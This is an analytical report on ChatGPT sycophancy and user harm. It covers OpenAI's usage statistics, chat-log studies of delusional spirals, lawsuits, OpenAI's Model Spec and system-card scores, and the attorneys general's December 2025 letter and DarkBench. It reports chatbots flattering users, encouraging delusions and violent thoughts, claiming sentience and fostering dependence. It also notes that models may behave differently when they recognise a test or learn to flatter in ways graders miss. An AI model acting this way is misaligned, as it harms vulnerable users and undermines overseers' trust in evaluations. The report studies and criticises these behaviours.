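All these experiments measure averages, which can hide severe harm to a few people. The main figures on how many users may be in serious trouble come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. The last column of the table applies the post's rates to that number, assuming the rates stayed the same.

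| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People at 900 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The rows can't be added up, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and that its system flags some conversations wrongly. With rare conditions, a few errors matter a lot. Suppose that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 300 of the other 999,500, it reports 700 per million, or 0.07%. More than four in ten of the people it flagged would then be errors. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.07%.)

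OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT. Even if its figures are accurate, they do not show that ChatGPT causes distress, because some of these people would have shown the same signs anyway. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many would have been in distress without it.

A comparison with people who don't use ChatGPT would help only partly. Mania can leave people sleepless and talkative, so it might lead to long conversations with a chatbot rather than result from them. Loneliness may also lead people to seek out a chatbot.

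The figures are equally poor evidence that ChatGPT is harmless. If it had caused a tenth of the possible cases of psychosis or mania in the table, that would be 63,000 people, but nobody could tell from a single count which cases would have occurred anyway. Attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, since nobody can be attached to it without using it. But OpenAI's figure for attachment doesn't show how many of those people would otherwise have relied on friends, on another app or on nobody.

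### Delusions in chat logs and clinics

Chat logs can at least show what a chatbot did when a user became delusional. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

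More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after expressions of romance or friendship, which suggests one way that emotional reliance and engagement could reinforce each other.

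Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so every case in the sample involves both a chatbot and a delusion. The study had no logs from similar people who stayed well, so it is unclear whether 80% is unusual, especially since chatbots flatter healthy users too. The study shows that chatbots joined in with delusions through long conversations, but not that the delusions would have been absent or milder if the chatbots had not done so.

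In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that a chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts combine with a person's existing vulnerability and intensive use to produce delusional ideas. They call this mechanism provisional. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest such mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

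Individual cases often have several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Perhaps the most plausible explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot worsens an existing illness, which could still do serious harm, because a person whose false beliefs meet with agreement has less reason to doubt them or seek help.

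### What the private lawsuits allege

The best-known individual case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued over his suicide that April. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say it validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family because OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, saying that he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

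Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, is the plaintiff in one of seven suits that two legal organisations brought against OpenAI in November 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics, although he had no history of mental illness. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking. It said it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

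Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on another plaintiff, who had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and he alleges that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The dispute about causation in his case would be over how much ChatGPT worsened an existing illness, whereas Brooks would have to show that his delusion wouldn't have taken hold, or wouldn't have lasted, without the chatbot.

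Adam Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update of 25 April 2025, and Brooks's conversation took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Neither case can therefore depend on the one version that OpenAI publicly admitted was too sycophantic. The plaintiffs have to argue that GPT-4o was dangerous in its normal state, so OpenAI's account of the update is less useful to them.

San Francisco had 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That count comes from one small local outlet. Coordination is a California procedure that brings similar cases from different courts before one judge, who handles their shared questions. Each plaintiff still has to prove what ChatGPT did to a particular person.

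The total number of private suits may well be higher, since not every case belongs to this group. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted five new private complaints in one week of October, in addition to the states' suits. That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases in San Francisco.

One of the suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. KQED reported on 1 December that the families were still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The growing number of suits shows that more people blame ChatGPT, but publicity and lawyers looking for clients would also increase that number.

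### What would settle the question

The experiments indicate that sycophantic advice makes ordinary users surer that they were right in a personal conflict, at least compared with critical advice, and may slightly reduce their satisfaction with other people. There is no good evidence that it makes the average user ill. Serious harm is plausible for people prone to delusions or suicidal thoughts, but the existing trials were far too small to detect it. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a trial the size of MIT's would include, on average, less than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

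A large A/B test could provide much better evidence. If 0.07% of users show such signs in a week and a more sycophantic model raises the rate by a tenth, to 0.077%, the standard formula gives a required sample of about 2.4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Few organisations could run a test that large, but OpenAI could do it with a small fraction of its users.

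OpenAI could test whether a less sycophantic model lowers the rate of harm, since it would be unethical to give people a model that the company expected to harm them. Automatic flags would not be enough to measure the result, because a warmer chatbot might lead people to reveal more about an illness they already had. Researchers would also need to interview a sample of participants from each group over several months or, with the participants' consent, check their medical records.

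OpenAI may already have some relevant data from its A/B test of the April 2025 update. It could check whether signs of distress later differed between the users who received the new model early and everyone else. The early group may have been too small, and its exposure too short, for a clear answer. No public document shows that OpenAI has made this comparison, but the states could ask for it.

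## OpenAI's safety policies on sycophancy and vulnerable users

When OpenAI ran that A/B test in April 2025, its Model Spec already had a rule against flattering people. The company first published the Spec in May 2024 and expanded it to 63 pages in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. Since the failed update, OpenAI has added release checks and product safeguards and has published test results. These measures vary considerably in scope.

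### What the Model Spec requires

The February 2025 version includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law noted. A passage quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) adds that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. ChatGPT should also give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question, offer honest criticism of their work and correct false assumptions. For example, if a user who loses money on every candle they sell asks ChatGPT to confirm that selling more will make up the loss, it should say no, just as it would if a sceptical accountant asked.

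These rules are fairly clear about facts and praise but vaguer about emotional support, because the model has to judge a user's best interests and the passage says only that the model "may" push back.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Since December 2025, the Model Spec has also included principles for users under 18, which go beyond a ban on romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that, with teenagers, ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk, should not lead them to depend on it emotionally and should not suggest that it is conscious or can feel.

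*Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as defining "how we want our AI models to behave". Training still has to produce the behaviour OpenAI intends, and in April 2025 it produced nearly the opposite.

### The release checks promised in May 2025

Besides adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI promised to change how it decides on a launch. A summary of the company's post-mortem, *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, lists the main changes:

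- Reviewers would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch criteria, and could block a model on qualitative signals even if its numbers looked good.
- Willing users could try a model in an "alpha" phase before its release.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.

The change to launch criteria is the most useful because it addresses what went wrong in April, when managers gave good scores more weight than testers' unease. An alpha phase might also have helped, since users noticed the flattery soon after release. However, volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may miss a problem that mainly affects people in distress. The list also sets no pass mark, so OpenAI can keep its promise and still release a model that does worse than the previous one, as it has since done at least twice.

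### Routing and break reminders

Some of OpenAI's safeguards work outside the model. One is routing, in which software chooses the model that answers each message. GPT-5 launched with a router in August 2025. It chooses based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In September 2025, OpenAI began using routing for safety too, sending sensitive conversations to a model it expected to handle them better.

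Routing fails if the software doesn't recognise the danger. A user might mention stopping medication in one chat and a secret mission in another, and neither message would necessarily look alarming by itself. OpenAI now has a partial remedy called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The company reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on tests involving self-harm and violence where the danger only becomes clear from context.

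Routing also depends on choosing the right model, and the right choice can change within weeks. On OpenAI's difficult mental health test, which measures the share of answers that comply with the company's policies, GPT-5's slower reasoning model scored 0.466 and the fast August 2025 model, GPT-5 Instant, scored 0.251. But an update on 3 October raised the fast model's score to 0.944. At least by this measure, a router that kept sending distressed users to the reasoning model after that date would have sent them to the weaker model.

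Break reminders, which ChatGPT has used since August 2025, are a simpler measure. A user can dismiss one with a click, and it doesn't make the next answer less flattering. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it seems unlikely to do much for someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret about the universe.

### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can manage certain settings and choose Quiet Hours. The system also notifies them in a limited set of high-risk situations, which OpenAI extended in August 2026 to include eating disorders. Parents can't read the teenager's private chats (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*).

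That limit protects teenagers who need to ask about something they can't discuss at home. It also means a parent may learn nothing about months of growing attachment if no single exchange triggers a notification. The bigger weakness is that the controls require a linked account, so they do nothing for a teenager who uses ChatGPT without their parents' knowledge.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies the teen protections without a parent's involvement. Adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age to remove the protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

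The software can mistakenly place adults in the teen version of ChatGPT and teens in the adult version. Adults are much more likely to get the mistake corrected because they have a reason to complain. A 15-year-old with access to the adult version probably won't report it, so the mistake can last for years. OpenAI has acknowledged that its automated systems make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

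### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Much of the teen version concerns schoolwork. ChatGPT can detect when a teenager is trying to shortcut an assignment and steer them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. The teen version also reminds users to take breaks and regularly reminds them that ChatGPT is an AI.

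Ortutay (2026) reported the launch for the Associated Press in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*. OpenAI says its safeguards can't guarantee an appropriate answer every time, though the headline makes the restrictions sound absolute. OpenAI's own tests support this. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on the models it released that month, the main model complied with the teen rules on emotional reliance in 92.1% of difficult cases and with those on eating disorders in 80.8%. Those cases are much harder than ordinary chats, so the failure rate in everyday use should be far lower. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on all six teen categories that OpenAI tests.

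In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The product had failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Tests designed to find failures don't show how often ordinary teenagers encounter them, but the criticism is fair because OpenAI presents its teen protections as the default for every teenager.

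The teen rules also concentrate on dangerous subjects and on attachment. They bar ChatGPT from acting as a girlfriend, but they add little to the general rule against flattery, such as telling a 14-year-old that a mediocre story is brilliant. Adults who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as bipolar disorder or recent bereavement, don't get the teen version.

### GPT-5's sycophancy score

OpenAI reports many of its safety tests in system cards, which it publishes alongside new models. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 was the first clear sign that the company had acted on its promise to test for sycophancy. OpenAI had each model answer conversations representative of real use and scored each answer for sycophancy. It also used the score as a reward signal in training. That signal resembles the penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that Shapira and colleagues later derived.

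OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). The card doesn't explain the scale, so 0.052 may not mean that 5.2% of the answers were sycophantic.

In early A/B tests, GPT-5's fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users, and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The difference matters if hundreds of millions of people use the product.

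These are large improvements, and the live result makes it less likely that GPT-5 had just learned to pass one set of questions. However, a model trained to satisfy a scoring system can also learn to flatter in ways the system doesn't detect. If OpenAI used a similar scoring system for the live test, neither test would detect that flattery.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent study, found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and reinforced delusions less. The study covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each with the two models, graded by two research assistants and by GPT-5 itself. Results differed greatly between the ChatGPT interface and the API, the connection that software developers and most automated tests use. A good score in an API test may therefore not carry over to ChatGPT.

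OpenAI's later system cards have much less on sycophancy itself. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no sycophancy score. The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has no section on the subject, and neither do the safety, health and alignment chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card. Recent cards do report tests for deception, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the newest models, has a section on one form of deception. However, a model that is honest about its own work can still be sycophantic, for example by praising a user's terrible plan.

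OpenAI may well still measure sycophancy internally, and if it does, the states can ask for the results. Outsiders have to rely mainly on figures from August 2025, which are several model generations old.

### Emotional reliance and mental health scores

Since October 2025, OpenAI has instead published scores on two closely related problems. The emotional reliance test checks whether ChatGPT encourages unhealthy dependence or attachment. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. In both tests, an AI grader judges whether answers break OpenAI's policies. A perfect score is 1.

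| Card | Models compared | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August and October versions | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.273 → 0.926 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (October) and GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.986 → 0.945 | 0.944 → 0.883 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.989 → 0.961 | 0.991 → 0.981 |

The large improvement in the first row is real but probably exaggerated. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and put the overall reduction in unsatisfactory answers at 65–80%.

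Scores from different cards are not comparable, so only the changes within a row are very informative. The same August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in October's card and 0.688 in November's.

In the second row, GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, broke the emotional reliance policy in 5.5% of test cases, compared with 1.4% for the model it replaced. Early live data also pointed to a decline in performance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI disclosed these results and said it was investigating, but still released the model. In OpenAI's defence, the test cases were close to a worst case, typically very long chats seeded with bad answers from older models, and GPT-5.1 Instant still did much better than the August version. But OpenAI had said six months earlier that behavioural problems could block a launch, and it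 did not block this one despite a measured decline in a closely related behaviour.

By 2026, OpenAI had replaced the fixed conversations with simulated ones, in which another AI system plays a difficult user and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that graders now check every reply instead of only the last. This is a better test of problems that develop slowly, but its scores can look more reassuring than they should. At 0.961, about 4 replies in 100 break the policy. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. (Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the real figure lower.)

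OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 Sol's declines in the table too small to be statistically significant. On a third test in the series, for self-harm, the score fell significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901, so the share of bad replies roughly tripled. OpenAI released the model after live experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the model if the experiments were large enough, but OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that early live results have wide error bars because such failures are so rare and A/B tests so small.

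### What a company's own tests can establish

OpenAI can compare two models on the same questions and check the result against real conversations, which few outsiders can do. Its tests are therefore good at detecting whether a new version is better or worse at something the company has thought to measure. OpenAI has also published several unflattering results, which makes the favourable ones more believable.

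OpenAI writes the policies, chooses the cases, builds the graders and decides which scores to publish. A high score means the model followed OpenAI's rules, which may be too lenient. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in GPT-5.5's mental health scores and objected that they only measure whether the model violated policy. OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it wrote that most evaluations in the field had focused on emergencies, and it released an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers ordinary conversations.

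Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI acknowledges this in the GPT-6 Astra card, warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution should apply to tests that use simulated users in distress, who may not sound quite like real ones.

The largest outside check is an August 2026 evaluation by Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. The evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic helped with it, including by providing anonymised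 information on how real people use their chatbots. Transluce could also test the older models only through the API. Still, the gap is large enough to be good evidence that the industry's models have improved, although those at the upper end of the range still have a serious problem.

### The week of testing before GPT-4o's release

Another dispute concerns GPT-4o's original launch on 13 May 2024, almost a year before the sycophantic update. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety testing into one week to meet the launch date. They also said that some staff had felt pressure to hurry and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

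OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the schedule had been tight but the team had completed the work, and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since staff can complete every planned test and still have too little time to think about the results.

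The Raine family makes a stronger allegation in its lawsuit, claiming that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, which had an event the next day, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. No court has ruled on these claims.

The hurried tests mainly concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or hacking, so the allegation, even if true, doesn't explain the sycophancy. OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy eleven months later, so another month of testing in 2024 would probably not have caught it. The episode is more relevant to how the company made decisions. If records show that managers cut testing short in May 2024 to meet a deadline, then overrode testers' doubts in April 2025 because of good user numbers, the second decision would look less like an isolated mistake.

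### Why the policies matter to investigators

OpenAI's rules and test results help show what it knew and when. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy predates the April update by more than two months. The GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, had already discussed the risk of users becoming emotionally reliant on the model. The November 2025 card shows that OpenAI knew of a possible decline in GPT-5.1 when it released the model.

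OpenAI's safety policies also show what the company told the public. Georgetown Law compared the Model Spec and OpenAI's promises of "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation" with the company's later admission that it hadn't tested the April update for sycophancy. It concluded that OpenAI had released the update prematurely. The comparison is persuasive on measurement, because OpenAI couldn't rigorously measure sycophancy without a test for it.

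The attorneys general have a weaker case on the Model Spec. OpenAI can say that the document sets out a goal, that no developer can make a model follow every rule, and that it published its failures in system cards. The attorneys general can answer that very few people read system cards, and that an ordinary user who hears of a rule against flattery will expect the product to follow it. Treating every unmet goal as a broken promise might also lead companies to publish vaguer rules and fewer test results.

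The public documents aren't enough to establish whether practice matched policy after April 2025. The launch reviews for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 would help, because they should record who saw the lower scores, whether anyone proposed a delay and why managers went ahead.

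## The attorneys general's December 2025 letter on sycophancy

On 9 December 2025, six months before New York served the subpoena, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from their chatbots. They set out 16 changes and asked each company to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The signers came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group.

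A joint letter has no legal force. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* suggests that it mainly serves to document that the companies were warned and had a chance to change, which could make a later lawsuit more persuasive. In 2017, for example, 37 attorneys general wrote to insurers about opioids. Eight years later, in the same week that the chatbot letter became public, one of the states behind the 2017 letter, West Virginia, sued UnitedHealth over seemingly related issues.

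### From sexualised chats to sycophancy

The attorneys general's previous joint letter to the same 13 companies, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published on 25 August, was about sexualised conversations with children and didn't mention sycophancy. Internal Meta documents had shown that the company allowed its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", some as young as eight. The 44 signers warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would answer for it, but didn't list any changes they wanted. They mentioned engagement only in passing, writing that companies benefiting from children's engagement have a legal obligation to them as consumers, and complaining that broken families are a "blip on engagement metrics" for large technology companies.

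Meta's written policy made the August complaint fairly simple. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, one of the letter's leaders, distinguished an algorithm that goes astray, which "can be fixed", from managers who adopt guidelines authorising such behaviour. Sycophancy is closer to an algorithm going astray. To blame companies for it, the attorneys general had to argue that the companies knew about it and hadn't done enough to fix it.

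The phrase "sycophantic and delusional" was in use by 25 November, when 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to ban state regulation of AI. Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, quotes them as "deeply troubled" by outputs that plunge people into "spirals of mental illness". The states therefore added sycophancy to their joint public case between late August and late November 2025, though individual offices may have been looking into it earlier. It also gave them an argument for keeping their power to regulate AI while President Trump was preparing an order to curb state AI laws.

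Thirty-four attorneys general signed both the August and December letters. Eight signed only the December letter, and ten signed only the August one, including those of California, Tennessee and North Carolina. Tennessee and North Carolina were two of the four states that had led in August. The departures are little evidence of disagreement, since none of the ten is known to have objected to the new subject.

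### Two definitions

In a footnote, the attorneys general define a model as sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval". It may do so by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers. Their examples are excessive flattery or agreement, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions "in ways that were not intended".

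The last four examples closely follow OpenAI's description of its April 2025 update, which makes the definition hard for OpenAI to dispute. It also means the states adopted OpenAI's position that the behaviour was unintended, which could be awkward for any state that later accuses the company of designing it.

The definition of a "delusional output" is much broader, covering any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including anthropomorphic ones, in which a chatbot presents itself as human-like. A wrong train time would count, and arguably "I'd be delighted to help" would too. The term describes the chatbot's answer, whether or not anybody believes it, whereas psychiatrists use "delusion" for a person's fixed false belief.

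The breadth matters because many of the demands apply to both kinds of output. Some cover only "dangerous" or "potentially harmful" outputs, which keeps them reasonable, but others have no such limit. Taken literally, the demand to publish response timelines for delusional outputs would cover every factual error a chatbot makes. The attorneys general presumably had more serious cases in mind, but a company trying to comply would have to guess which errors the demand covers.

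### The argument and its sources

The attorneys general cite the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 to show that training on user approval favours agreement. They also cite OpenAI's admission in that post that sycophancy raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. This is the best-supported part of the letter, because OpenAI itself had admitted the problem. However, the attorneys general attribute the admission to "GenAI developers" and cite only OpenAI, so it is much weaker evidence against the other 12 companies.

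For harm, they list nine kinds of incident:

- five fatal cases, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California
- domestic violence, poisoning, hospitalisation for psychosis and other "delusional spirals"

Seven of the nine rest on journalism, one on a court order and one on a medical case report. The attorneys general first write that reports have "implicated" chatbots in these events, which is accurate. A few lines later they write that sycophantic and delusional outputs "have harmed" people, including people with no earlier vulnerability. News reports can't establish that the outputs caused harm, for the same reasons that chat logs and lawsuits can't.

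Several incidents also have little to do with flattery. The poisoning case was bromism, caused by taking too much bromide, and a person can be poisoned by bad advice without any praise. Another case involved a Meta chatbot that insisted it was real and invited a retired man to New York. Such cases fit the argument mainly because "delusional" covers anything false. The quotations from chatbots are closer to the point. One told a user, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'", which is the kind of reassurance that could discourage someone from seeking help. (The footnotes for these quotations seem to be misnumbered, each pointing to a source two places too early.)

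Eight of the ten examples involving children come from one report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action on Character.AI, another company's app for chatting with invented characters. One of the eight is directly about engagement, since bots claimed to feel abandoned, apparently to keep children chatting for longer.

The attorneys general also classify sycophantic and delusional outputs as dark patterns, citing a benchmark called DarkBench. Finally, they write that they are "concerned" that the companies are violating four kinds of state law, which require them to:

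- warn users of risks
- avoid marketing defective products
- refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices
- protect children's privacy online

The attorneys general cite no statutes for these four duties. They do cite several states' criminal provisions against encouraging crimes or suicide, and Maryland's and Vermont's laws on designing online services for children. Inside Investigator notes that many of these laws aren't specific to AI. That was useful in December 2025, because Trump's order targeted state regulation of AI and left child-safety laws alone.

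### DarkBench

The attorneys general cite DarkBench twice, the second time to support the statement that companies could be liable for dark patterns. DarkBench is a computer science paper, and the only law it discusses is the European Union's AI Act, so it can't support a claim about state law. It can support the narrower claim that some researchers classify sycophancy as a dark pattern.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models on 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. They wrote some of the prompts themselves and used language models to write the rest. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 9,240 replies. Three of the models then judged whether each reply, including their own, showed the behaviour, and human annotators checked a sample. On average, 48% of the replies were judged to show it.

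| Behaviour | How the prompts provoke it | All 14 models | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking (changing the user's meaning) | Ask the model to rephrase an opinion | 79% | 52% |
| "User retention" | A lonely user asks for a friend | 77% | 84% |
| Harmful content | Ask for something dangerous | 55% | 80% |
| Posing as human-like | Ask about the model's personality | 35% | 33% |
| Favouring its own brand | Ask which chatbot is best | 29% | 63% |
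| Sycophancy | The user voices a conspiracy theory | 13% | 16% |

The attorneys general don't mention that sycophancy was the rarest of the six categories. The low figure isn't very reassuring, though, because the prompts are about flat-Earth theories and similar beliefs. A model may reject such beliefs and still praise a bad business plan or take the user's side in a quarrel. The AI judges were also unreliable on this category. Their agreement with the human annotators ranged from 0.27 to 0.73, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

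The 77% for "user retention" is weaker evidence on engagement than it looks, because it doesn't measure whether anyone came back. The judges looked for attempts to foster a sense of friendship. In one prompt, a user who has had a terrible day says they have nobody to talk to and could "really use a friend right now". A warm reply to that person might be manipulative or just kind. No users took part in the study, so it can't show that any reply changed what someone did.

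Kran and colleagues also say that their prompts are adversarial, so 48% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. They tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their products, and before OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025.

*DarkBench+*, a larger follow-up by Liu, Jing and colleagues, tested nearly 40 models in English and Chinese and suggests that the scores depend heavily on the prompts and judges. "User retention" was the most common behaviour, at about 75% in English. But GPT-4o scored only 36% on it, less than half its score in the original DarkBench, and about 2% on sycophancy. The follow-up makes DarkBench a poor basis for claims about how often ChatGPT manipulates people, but it came out after the letter, so the attorneys general couldn't have used it.

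### The 16 demands

The table groups the attorneys general's demands by purpose, using the letter's numbering.

| Purpose | Demands | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and training | 1, 2, 5 | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release; write policies on these outputs and on dark patterns; train the people who supply human feedback |
| Warnings | 4, 10 | Keep a warning permanently on the chat screen; notify users who were exposed to harmful outputs |
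| Recall | 3 | Withdraw a product if the company can't stop dangerous outputs |
| Outside audit | 8 | Accept independent audits that regulators can review; let academics test models before release and publish freely |
| Reporting | 9, 11, 12, 13 | Log incidents and fixes publicly; publish complaint statistics, data sources and test results; protect staff who raise concerns |
| Children and emergencies | 14, 15, 16 | Block illegal outputs on child accounts; adapt conversations to age; decide when to alert parents, doctors or police |
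| Incentives | 6, 7 | Separate revenue from safety decisions; make named executives responsible |

The demand for pre-release testing is the most clearly justified, given the April 2025 failure, and OpenAI had introduced such testing for sycophancy by the time of the letter. Its later system cards contain little or nothing on sycophancy, so they don't meet the further demand to publish results before each release.

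The demand to train everyone who provides human feedback makes sense for paid raters, who could learn not to reward flattery. But the main suspected cause of the April failure was thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users, and no company can train hundreds of millions of them. A rule on how much weight those clicks may have would have addressed the problem more directly.

A chatbot is easier to recall than a car because the company can replace the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The attorneys general suggest that companies publicly commit to responding to high-risk outputs within 24 hours. It is harder to settle who decides whether an output is dangerous enough to justify a recall, particularly when many users like the model and would protest at losing it.

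### Separating revenue from safety

The sixth demand reads, in full, "Separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." The attorneys general don't explain it, and it could mean at least three things:

- The people who approve a model's release have no revenue targets.
- Reviewers don't consider revenue or usage figures when they judge whether a model is safe.
- Developers don't train models on user signals chosen because they bring in money.

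A rule on what reviewers may consider would probably have made the most difference in April 2025, when managers let good user numbers outweigh the doubts of expert testers. But OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't apply, because thumbs-up clicks and return visits measure whether people like a product, not revenue. A ban on training with such signals would address the cause more directly, but it would also remove useful information about bad answers, and the wording of the demand doesn't really cover such a ban.

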